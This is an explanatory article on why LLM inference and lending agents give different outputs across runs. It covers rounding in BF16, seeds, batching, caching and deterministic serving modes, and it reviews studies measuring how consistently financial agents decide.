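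### How a rounding difference changes a decision

Most of these differences have no visible effect. Greedy decoding depends only on which logit is the largest, so a tiny change matters only when the top two are nearly equal. BF16 makes near-ties more likely because it can represent few numbers. Its 7-bit mantissa divides the range from 8 to 16 into 128 steps of 0.0625, so a logit can be 12.0625 or 12.125 but nothing in between.

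Suppose a model is about to write "approve" or "refuse", and the order of addition slightly changes its logits before they are rounded to BF16.

| Run | "Approve" before and after rounding | "Refuse" before and after rounding | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.090 → 12.0625 | 12.070 → 12.0625 | A tie |
| 2 | 12.095 → 12.125 | 12.070 → 12.0625 | Approve |
| 3 | 12.090 → 12.0625 | 12.095 → 12.125 | Refuse |

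Between the first two runs, rounding turned a change of 0.005 in one logit into a full step of 0.0625. When tokens tie for the highest logit, the software typically picks the one that comes first in the model's vocabulary, an order that has nothing to do with the applicant.

Researchers have observed such reversals in real models. In one of the H100 runs by Qi and colleagues, a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step and two tokens swapped places. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so this was the smallest change possible. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap in the first run was about 0.125, which is one or two BF16 steps, depending on the size of the logits, so a change that small was enough to close it.

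After one token changes, the two runs continue from different texts. Gond and colleagues found that outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens but rarely matched for long after the first difference. In a credit memo, one run might describe the applicant's income as "variable" and go on to explain why that is a risk, while another might call it "growing" and explain why that is reassuring. At the verdict, the logit gap between approval and refusal may be 3 or more in each run, but in opposite directions. A validator who looked only at the logits for the verdict would see a confident refusal and a confident approval, even though the runs diverged because of a near-tie 200 tokens earlier.

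Yuan and colleagues found that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, the two most likely next tokens often have very similar probabilities. A bank that asks for detailed reasoning before each decision therefore makes numerical variation more likely to change the output, although it may have good reasons to want the detail.

### What a seed can and cannot do

Many agents sample tokens at a temperature above zero. Developers often set a seed to make the sampling repeatable, because the software draws its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed.

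*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, explains how a pseudorandom number selects a token. The software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose segment contains the number. If "approve" has a probability of 0.60 and "refuse" 0.40, "approve" covers the line from 0 to 0.60, so a draw of 0.59 selects "approve". The result will be the same every time if the seed and the probabilities stay the same.

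But the probabilities come from the logits, which the seed does not control. If the gap between the two logits shrinks by one step of 0.0625, the probability of "approve" falls from 0.60 to about 0.585, and the same draw of 0.59 now selects "refuse". In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities move when other requests share the GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This fits the softmax formula, in which a small change in a logit has little effect on a token that is almost certain.

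A seed may not even fix the random numbers used to sample tokens. If the server ties its random number generator to a position in the batch instead of to the request, the same request can receive different numbers when its position changes. At temperature zero a seed has no effect, because nothing is sampled at random.

Random draws cause far more variation than rounding in an agent that samples freely. If two possible outputs have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, two unseeded runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a rounding difference that moves the first probability to 0.585 barely changes that rate. Rounding matters mainly when a bank has already removed the random draws or relies on a seed to reproduce a particular decision.

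Providers promise little about how reliably a seed will reproduce an output. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs when a request is repeated with the same seed and settings. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the system fingerprint, a code that changes when the company alters its server configuration, and warns of a small chance that responses will differ even if the fingerprints match. Microsoft's *reproducible output*, about the same feature on its own cloud, describes some variation even then as "not uncommon" and expects more of it in longer outputs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, gives a similar warning about seeds in its reference pages for Google's models.

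The seed parameter may also disappear. A developer who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum reported that the company's newer interface had no seed and that the older one marked it as deprecated. A forum post is weak evidence of OpenAI's plans, but a bank would be unwise to base its validation on a seed.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that identical outputs are the wrong goal. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single repeatable answer hides how often the model would have given another, including a rare and dangerous one. This is a good argument about testing, because an agent that approves an applicant with seed 42 reveals very little about what it would do with seed 43. It is less persuasive about records, because a bank may have to account for its decision about a particular applicant, and reproducing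 that decision exactly would help.

### Hardware, precision and model design

The type of GPU can change the result even when batching has no effect. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the tensor cores in different GPU designs add up their products differently. A provider with several generations of GPU could process an application on one type on Monday and an identical application on another type on Tuesday.

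The number of GPUs can also change the output. Large models often don't fit on a single GPU, so providers use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes part of each sum. The GPUs then add their parts together, so the order of addition depends on the number of GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that keep the order of addition fixed, both within and across GPUs.

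The numerical precision at which a model runs can also change its output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) documents prompts for which the same model chooses different tokens in BF16 and FP16. Rounding errors change the chosen token much less often in FP32 because they are far smaller, but FP32 needs about twice as much memory. A provider could move a model to a format that uses less memory without changing the model's name.

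Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the highest-scoring few, perhaps eight out of 128. If the eighth and ninth have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is used. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as a way routers amplify tiny differences. The effect can be much larger than the rounding error that caused it, because the token then passes through different weights. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by computing in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order.

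Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The rules for accepting or rejecting a proposal should leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. But the large model processes several tokens of a request at a time instead of one, which can change how its kernels divide their sums. When the agent is sampling, accepting and rejecting proposals can also use up random numbers, so the same seed may give different text when speculative decoding is on.

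Joshi and colleagues also list updates to drivers, software libraries and the model itself as a cause, since a provider may release a new version under an old name. A new version can change an answer even when no two logits are close, and it can change many applicants' answers in the same direction. This is more serious for a validator than rounding, because it means the bank is using a model it has not tested.

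### Prefix caching

A model's KV cache holds the keys and values it stores for attention. Providers often keep this cache after a request ends so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it instead of recomputing it. This is called prefix caching, and it suits a lending agent because every application may start with the same 20 pages of instructions and credit policy. Unlike a response cache, which returns a stored answer, prefix caching still has the model generate a new answer each time.

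In exact arithmetic, stored and newly computed keys and values would be equal. In practice they can differ, because the server may have computed the stored ones in a different batch or divided the text at different points. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. With no cache, it would process all 128 tokens in four blocks, so it would group the sums differently.

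Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models with and without a KV cache on the same hardware. The outputs diverged in FP16, even under greedy decoding, but not in FP32. They conclude that rounding is the only cause of the divergence. However, the runs with a cache were more accurate in eight of nine conditions, which is odd because rounding errors have no obvious tendency to favor correct answers.

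Lorup (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, pausing a model partway through its reasoning and comparing two ways of continuing from identical tokens. One kept the KV cache from the original run, and the other rebuilt it in a single pass. The continuations often differed in BF16 but never in FP32. When Lorup swapped the two caches, every continuation that had differed followed the cache it received, which is strong evidence that the difference came from the cache. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the two methods.

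An agent could give different outputs for identical requests depending on how long it waits for a tool. If a credit bureau replies quickly, the server may still have the conversation's cache. After a long wait, the server may have discarded the cache and have to rebuild it from the same text, with slightly different numbers.

### What the agent adds

The causes above apply to a single call to a model. An agent makes several calls, and the program around the model may not send it the same text twice. Hydari and Iqbal identify four places where variation can enter the agent's loop: the state, meaning everything the agent has to work with when a round begins; the text the model generates; the action the program reads from that text; and the observation a tool returns.

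The state often includes retrieved documents. A lending agent might search the bank's credit policy and put the three most relevant passages into the prompt. If the third and fourth passages have nearly equal relevance scores, a small numerical change or a newly added document can swap them. Putting the same three passages in a different order also changes the prompt, as can any memory the agent keeps from earlier cases.

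Small differences in the model's text can produce quite different actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, so the two runs return different customers. In tests by Qi and colleagues, changing only how the server batched the requests altered the function call in two of 188 queries. If the program can't read the model's text as a valid action, it may send the model an error message and ask it to try again, and that message then stays in the prompt for the rest of the run.

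Observations vary because the data behind the tools change, for example when an applicant's bank balance falls overnight. Many agents also receive the current date. If the policy requires six months in a job, an applicant can fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday, and both decisions would be correct. A tool result may contain a timestamp or a new reference number, which changes the text without changing any relevant fact.

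The timing of tool replies can also change the output. If the agent asks for a credit report and an employment check at the same time, the program may add the results to the model's input in the order they arrive. If the program waits only five seconds for each tool and the credit report takes 5.1 seconds, the model receives an error instead. The agent may then try again, use another source or decide without the report.

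A validator can tell whether a difference arose inside or outside the model call by comparing the exact text the program sent to the model at each step. If the texts were identical but the replies differed, the cause is sampling, numerical variation or a change to the model or its servers. If the texts already differed, the cause is the program, the tools or an earlier reply.

### Which sources a bank can control

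A bank that uses a hosted model controls its own program and test data but very little of the provider's system. It can control more if it runs the model itself.

| Source of variation | Can a user of a hosted model control it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws in sampling | Partly | Set the temperature to zero or fix a seed, where the provider allows it |
| Batch size and server load | No | A bank running its own model can use batch-invariant kernels |
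| Kernels that vary from run to run | No | A bank running its own model can repeat single requests and turn off kernels that vary |
| Type and number of GPUs | Rarely | A bank running its own model can keep both fixed |
| Numerical precision | Rarely | A bank running its own model can fix the format or use FP32 |
| Prefix caching | Sometimes | Turn it off if the provider makes it optional |
| Mixture-of-experts routing | Only through the choice of model | Choose a model without experts; a bank running its own can also control the numerical causes |
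| Speculative decoding | Rarely | A bank running its own model can turn it off |
| Driver, library and server updates | No | Watch the system fingerprint, where there is one, for signs of a change |
| Model updates | Partly | Request a fixed, dated version, if the provider offers one |
| Retrieved documents and their order | Yes, if the bank runs the search | Freeze the document collection and break ties by a fixed rule |
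| Live data | In tests | Use a saved copy of the data or recorded tool results |
| Clock | Usually | Give the agent and its tools a fixed date |
| Tool timing | Partly | Add results in a fixed order; in tests, use recorded results and delays |
| Retries and fallbacks | Partly | Fix the rules and log every attempt |

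## Experiments on single model calls

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of rounding differences by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

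All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct. The lab counted distinct texts but did not report how many of the later differences changed a fact.

It then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels and got 1,000 identical answers. The model and prompt were the same in both tests, so the kernels almost certainly caused the change. A thousand matching answers alone can't rule out deviations in up to about 0.3% of runs, but the kernels also remove a known cause of variation.

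LMSYS tested the deterministic mode of its serving software, SGLang, on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. In normal mode, 50 trials of a single prompt gave three or four different texts, depending on the attention kernel. When the prompt included 2,048 tokens from a long document, the trials gave between 10 and 18 different texts. In deterministic mode, every test gave a single text. Two of the normal-mode tests also gave a single text in all 50 trials, although that mode is not deterministic.

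### Changing the hardware and the precision

A provider may move a bank's requests between machines as well as between batches. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used greedy decoding under 12 settings, combining two types of Nvidia GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, for one model that reasons at length before answering and one that does not.

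| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24, 30 competition problems | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500, 500 problems | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9.15-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On the larger test, changing the settings altered at least part of the reasoning model's text for over 90% of the problems in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. Most changes in wording therefore seem not to have affected the share of correct answers.

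An average can stay stable while individual answers change. If ten loan applicants change from approval to refusal and ten others change from refusal to approval, the bank's approval rate stays the same, but 20 people have received a different decision. A validator should therefore compare the decisions applicant by applicant.

Answer length also varied. On the AIME problems in BF16, the reasoning model's output length had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens between settings, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison is rough because the models had different limits on output length. Such variation would noticeably affect a bank's costs, and a run that reaches the limit may end before the model gives a verdict.

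Fu and colleagues measured the probabilities that four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters assigned to tokens. They gave each model ten exam questions, 50 times each, in batches of 2 to 16 with other randomly chosen questions, on three kinds of Nvidia GPU and a Huawei AI chip. About 90% of the token probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. These figures understate the effect because they cover the ten most likely tokens at each step, most of which had almost no chance of being selected. The results were similar on all four chips.

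These results suggest that a validator may be able to estimate how sensitive an answer is from one run, by looking for steps where several tokens had substantial probabilities. The validator could then use this estimate to decide which applications to repeat most often. The estimate would be rough, since a near-tie between "and" and "but" may not matter to the decision. The method also requires a provider that returns token probabilities.

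Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. But Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in a batch of fixed size, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs. A bank therefore can't assume that either small or large batches are safer, and should test under the load it expects.

### Do larger models vary more?

In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), who both worked at IBM, ran the experiment closest to a bank's own work. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase from retrieved passages; writing an SQL database query; and writing a client message with a required disclaimer. They ran each model 16 times per task at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, or 480 runs in total. They fixed the seeds and the order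 of the retrieved passages. The table shows how often the outputs were identical at temperature zero.

| Model | Service | Annual reports | SQL | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ollama, run locally | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | IBM watsonx.ai | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IBM watsonx.ai | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM watsonx.ai | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
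| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM watsonx.ai | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number in most of the model names is the size in billions of parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that variation in the largest models is "an emergent property of model architecture". They advise banks to use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for credit decisions, and classify the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant.

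Sixteen runs is a small sample, so the reported 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from 3.5% to 36% for GPT-OSS-120B and from about 81% to 100% for the models that scored 100%. A model that departed from its usual output in 5% of runs would still produce 16 identical outputs 44% of the time. Even so, the gap between the smallest models and GPT-OSS-120B is far too large to be due to chance.

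The cause of this difference is unclear because the study had only one model at each size, each from a different developer. Qwen ran on a local machine, where its requests were presumably not batched with other customers' requests. Granite and GPT-OSS-120B ran on the same cloud service, so the choice of provider cannot explain the gap between those two. But the provider may have run them on different GPUs, with different kernels and amounts of traffic. GPT-OSS-120B is also a mixture-of-experts model that generates reasoning before its answer, and both features can increase variation. Granite 3 8B is an ordinary dense model.

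Experiments that control more of these factors give little support to the idea that model size is the cause. Fu and colleagues compared four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that their token probabilities varied by similar amounts, though all four are much smaller than 120 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab, however, got 1,000 identical outputs from a 235-billion-parameter model by changing only the kernels. The developers of vLLM list GPT-OSS-120B itself among the models on which they have verified batch invariance.

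Small models can also vary a great deal. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the reasoning model whose text changed on over 90% of problems had 7 billion parameters, the same size as the Qwen model that scored 100% at IBM. In the IBM results, the larger Llama 3.3 70B matched the small models on two of the three tasks. Khatchadourian and Franco are also inconsistent about the cause. They attribute the variation of 120B models to batch effects in one passage, and write in another that architecture matters more than scale.

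Larger models probably do vary more in practice, because they often need several GPUs and more of them are mixtures of experts. But a bank that chose a small model for its consistency might lose accuracy when the serving software can provide that consistency. The 3-billion-parameter model was perfectly consistent, but it approved all 32 of Han's applicants. A better test would run one model on one set of applications with batch-invariant kernels on and then off.

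### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A batch-invariant kernel is slower because it can't adapt its work to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's attention kernel, for example, always splits 1,000 earlier tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232. The grouping depends only on the length of the text, not on how busy the server is.

The server must also divide long prompts consistently. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally, the server would read the whole first prompt and fill the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second, so the point where it cuts the second prompt would depend on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of a fixed size, here 2,048 tokens, and leaves the rest for the next pass.

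Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary with the software and the workload. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B in 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and in 42 seconds with the lab's improved deterministic version, about 62% longer. LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average with two attention kernels, and 45% to 55% slower with a third. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

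Gond and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, tested SGLang's deterministic mode with Llama 3.1 8B. On large jobs, it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than normal mode. The slowdown was greater on a busy server. With 18 new requests per second, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 71 seconds, compared with 17 seconds in normal mode.

They also found that one customer's need for determinism can slow everyone else's requests. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

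These slowdowns matter a lot to a provider with millions of users, and they help explain why hosted services do not turn such kernels on by default. They matter less to a lender. A bank that handles 100,000 applications a year receives about 270 a day, and few applicants would mind if each decision took twice as long.

### Higher precision

Running the whole model in FP32 makes the rounding errors smaller rather than fixing the order of addition. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it cut the share of MATH500 problems with differing output texts from over 90% to 2.2%. It also took roughly twice as long as BF16 and used more memory.

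Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before the model uses it. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the texts differed between settings.

Neither version guarantees identical output, because FP32 arithmetic also involves rounding. But the 12 settings included different types and numbers of GPUs, and batch-invariant kernels do not necessarily prevent differences caused by changing these. Batch-invariant kernels suit a bank that wants exact repetition and can keep its hardware fixed, while FP32 may be more useful to one that expects to move its model between machines and can tolerate an occasional difference.

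### Checking tokens after the fact

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42, which lets the server generate text with its ordinary fast kernels and then checks the result. This is practical because the next token rarely changes if the preceding text and stored values are the same, and most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever they process the same number of tokens. A check on a fixed number of tokens therefore gives the same result each time, even though ordinary generation may not.

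Suppose that the model is writing a credit memo and the server checks four tokens at a time.

1. The server reads the application without arbitrarily mixing it with other customers' prompts. This makes the memo's first word, "Income", deterministic.
2. It generates the next three words in an ordinary batch: "is", "stable", "and". These are only candidates, and the user does not see them yet.
3. It runs the four words "Income is stable and" through the same model in one pass of fixed size, and notes which word the model would choose after each.
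4. After "Income", the model again chooses "is", so the server accepts that word. After "is", it chooses "variable" where the fast run had "stable". The server accepts "variable" and throws away "stable" and "and".
5. It replaces the keys and values stored during the fast run with those from the check, because small differences in them could affect later words.
6. It sends the accepted words to the user and continues from "Income is variable".

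If all three candidates had passed, the server would have accepted them and the model's next word. Every check yields at least one new word, so the process cannot get stuck. At the end of a text, the server pads the last group with dummy tokens to keep its size constant.

Small groups of tokens use the GPU inefficiently, but large ones waste more work when an early token fails. When users' requests arrived over time, the server regenerated about 7% of tokens with groups of 32, and 46% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small groups from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

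When one of 11 requests had to be deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary server's 931. When every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads. The speed tests used only one model, although LLM-42 also worked on several others.

The prototype cannot reuse stored keys and values between turns of a conversation or share them between requests. This limitation is particularly relevant to agents. If a lending agent called the model ten times, the model would have to process the agent's instructions and the growing case file from the beginning each time. The prototype also pauses all other requests during a check.

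### What engines and providers offer in late 2026

A bank that runs an open model itself can turn on a deterministic mode in either of two widely used serving engines. vLLM's developers describe the output as deterministic and independent of batch size or the order of requests, but still label the feature beta. The mode was limited to Nvidia's H- and B-series GPUs in an earlier version of the vLLM documentation, but now also covers older Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. It still doesn't support some models when they are split across several GPUs, because of the models' dimensions, but none of the models on the tested list has this problem.

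SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* goes further on random sampling, with the assurance that the same seed always produces the same response across runs. SGLang achieves this by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $u_i$ is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. This rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Since $u_i$ comes from the request's own seed, other requests in the batch do not affect it.

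In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless a request supplies another. A validator could therefore run one application a hundred times at temperature 0.7, get the same memo every time, and conclude that the agent is stable, even though the runs amount to a single sample. To see the spread of answers, the validator has to change the seed on each run.

A deterministic mode also needs testing on the bank's own hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compared outputs with and without speculative decoding. With batch invariance on, the outputs should have matched, and they did on other hardware, but the test failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 GPUs. SGLang's developers provide a test that should report exactly one unique output, and a bank could run it after every update.

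Repeated requests can expose serious faults as well as harmless rounding differences. Khatchadourian and Franco report that Anthropic traced random anomalies in Claude's answers in 2025 to a sampling algorithm that had a compilation error and failed only at certain batch sizes. A validator who dismissed all variation as normal for language models would have missed this fault.

Hosted services come with much weaker guarantees of reproducibility, even with a seed. OpenAI says it may change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. It also says in its current API reference that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so a bank must check whether each model it considers supports the seed.

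In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user recommends an extremely low value of top-p as a substitute for the seed. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, so a tiny value leaves only the most likely one. This is equivalent to greedy decoding, and rounding differences can still change the result.

A bank that needs exact repetition should therefore run an open model itself or negotiate a contract for a deterministic service. With an ordinary hosted model, it has to expect outputs to vary, measure the variation and set limits on it.

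### The case against identical outputs

Joshi and colleagues object that a single repeatable answer hides the others a model might give. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different answers stay the same across seeds and hardware, for example 90% approvals and 10% refusals. Semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes.

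They report that some models which looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed often when the prompt's wording or order changed. Rare harmful answers appeared only when they sampled repeatedly. Deterministic inference also makes exploits dependable. An applicant who discovers a phrase that wins approval could pass it on, and it would work every time in the same application.

The usual reply, which answers much of the objection, is that a bank can measure the spread of answers before it deploys the model in a fixed setting. The validator runs each test application with several hundred seeds, and the bank then uses one fixed seed or greedy decoding for real decisions.

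The validator must also test the deployed setting, because greedy decoding may not give the decision that sampling gives most often. Suppose a memo begins with "Stable" with probability 0.4, "Seasonal" with 0.3 and "Variable" with 0.3. If "Stable" always leads to approval and the other two words always lead to refusal, greedy decoding will produce an approval every time, although 60% of sampled memos would lead to refusal.

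A fixed mode also doesn't reduce the model's uncertainty. If the agent approves an applicant with half the seeds and refuses with the other half, fixing the seed at 42 makes the outcome repeatable but no less arbitrary. The bank would do better to send such applications to an underwriter. It could run the agent on each new application with five or ten fixed seeds, and let the agent decide only when every run gives the same result. This costs more, but the procedure is still reproducible if the bank uses a deterministic engine.

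A fixed mode also doesn't ensure that similar applicants receive similar decisions. A deterministic model can respond differently to "self-employed plumber" and "plumber, self-employed". Joshi and colleagues are right that validators should vary the wording as well as the seed. Varying the wording may be the more important test for a lender, because customers often describe the same circumstances but almost never in identical words.

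### From one call to an agent

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the prompt and looked at the answer, whereas an agent writes part of its own next prompt. If two runs of a call produce the same text 98% of the time, two runs of an agent that makes ten such calls will match throughout only about 82% of the time, even if every tool returns the same data. Once the texts differ, the agent may request different documents in each run, and measurements of single calls cannot show whether both runs will still reach the same decision.

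The difference may also be harmless. An agent could check an applicant's income before the credit report in one run and after it in another, and still gather the same facts and reach the same verdict. Single-call experiments therefore cannot show whether an agent will be more or less stable than its model.

Another limitation is that none of the tasks resembles a decision on a borderline loan. They are a biography, a maths problem and a database query, which are easy to compare between runs. LMSYS also turned off prefix caching, which agents use heavily, in all its speed tests. To measure how often a lending agent's decision changes between runs, a validator has to run the whole agent repeatedly, with its own tools, instructions and applications.

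## Repeated-run experiments on agents

Suppose a validator runs a lending agent three times on one application, with the same instructions and with tools that return the same saved data. The agent refuses the applicant every time, but the steps it takes differ between runs.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit report; bank statements for 12 months | Refuse |
| 2 | Bank statements for 12 months; credit report | Refuse |
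| 3 | Credit report; bank statements for 3 months | Refuse |

Whether this agent repeated itself depends on what the validator compares. The agent made the same decision and used the same set of tools in all three runs. It used the tools in the same order in runs 1 and 3, but in a different order in run 2. If the validator also compares the arguments (what the agent asked each tool for) and the results, no two runs match.

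### Measuring agreement

Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, scores each case by the share of runs that match the most common version. If $x_i$ is whatever the validator compares in run $i$, and there are $N$ runs, then

$$A_x = \max_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i = v],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if run $i$ produced version $v$ and 0 if it did not. When $x$ is the decision, this is decision agreement. When $x$ is the ordered list of tools, or the full calls with arguments and results, it is path agreement. The agent above has a decision agreement of 100%, and a path agreement of 67% for ordered tools and 33% for full calls. With three runs, 33% is the lowest possible score.

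Case unanimity is stricter. It is the share of the $n$ test cases in which all $k$ runs match:

$$U_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_{c,1} = x_{c,2} = \dots = x_{c,k}]$$

If an agent gives decision $j$ with probability $p_j$, then $k$ independent runs are unanimous with probability $\sum_j p_j^k$, which falls as $k$ grows. The table shows this probability and the expected scores on three other measures for an agent that splits 90/10 between two decisions and for one that splits 50/50.

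| Measure | 90/10, 3 runs | 90/10, 8 runs | 50/50, 3 runs | 50/50, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all runs agree | 73% | 43% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Share matching the most common decision | 91% | 90% | 75% | 64% |
| Share matching the first run | 88% | 84% | 67% | 56% |
| Share of pairs of runs that match | 82% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

An agent that decides by coin toss can look reliable, because it scores 75% on decision agreement over three runs. A bank therefore shouldn't accept any of these percentages without knowing the number of runs. The share of matching pairs is the easiest to compare between studies because its expected value does not depend on the number of runs.

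The third measure suits an audit, in which the first run is the decision on file. Khatchadourian used it in the March 2026 version of *Replayable Financial Agents*, counting the first run as a match with itself. According to *DFAH-Bench*, comparing runs with the most common version instead of the first run raised the scores of four hosted configurations by 2.3 to 5.3 points and those of one local configuration by up to 12.7, although the agents were no steadier. (A configuration is a model together with its provider, settings and surrounding program.)

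### Repeating a decision and getting it right

Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. If an agent succeeds on a case with probability $p$, its pass^k for that case is $p^k$. Pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, $1-(1-p)^k$, so it rises with more attempts while pass^k falls. Pass@k may matter to a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but it is less relevant to a lender, which usually acts on the one decision it gets.

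Pass^k counts a run as a success only if its decision is correct. If the right decision is "refer" and the agent refuses in all eight runs, its decision agreement is perfect but its pass^8 is zero. When each case has exactly one correct decision, pass^k cannot exceed the chance that all k runs agree. The March version of *Replayable Financial Agents* treated repeated behaviour as a direct measure of pass^k, but this holds only if "success" means reproducing the original decision, whether or not it was correct.

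Mehta cites a result from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 60% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had had the same 60% chance of success, the model would have passed under 2% of them on all eight attempts, so it must have passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. This pattern is easier for a bank to manage than uniform unreliability, because a validator can look for the kinds of cases the agent fails and withhold them from it.

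Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency that does not reward accuracy. For a task with an observed success rate $\hat p$, they use

$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 for one that succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They corrected the calculation after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

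This formula also depends on the number of runs. With the five runs they used, an agent with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average. Because the formula uses only success and failure, it treats two different wrong decisions as consistent. If a loan should have been approved, for example, refusing it in one run and referring it to an underwriter in another would count as consistent, although the applicant would care about the difference.

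### Financial agents run repeatedly

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian ran agents eight times on each of ten compliance alerts and ten cases of faulty financial data. For each data fault, the agent could fix it automatically, escalate it or quarantine the data. Qwen2.5 7B, a small local model, reached the same decision in all eight runs of every case, but its most common decision was right for only 40% of the alerts and 70% of the data faults. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all eight runs for six of the alerts and four of the data faults, and was right on 40% of the alerts and 80% of the data faults. For both models, the share of cases in which every run called the same tools in the same order was equal to the share in which every run reached the same decision.

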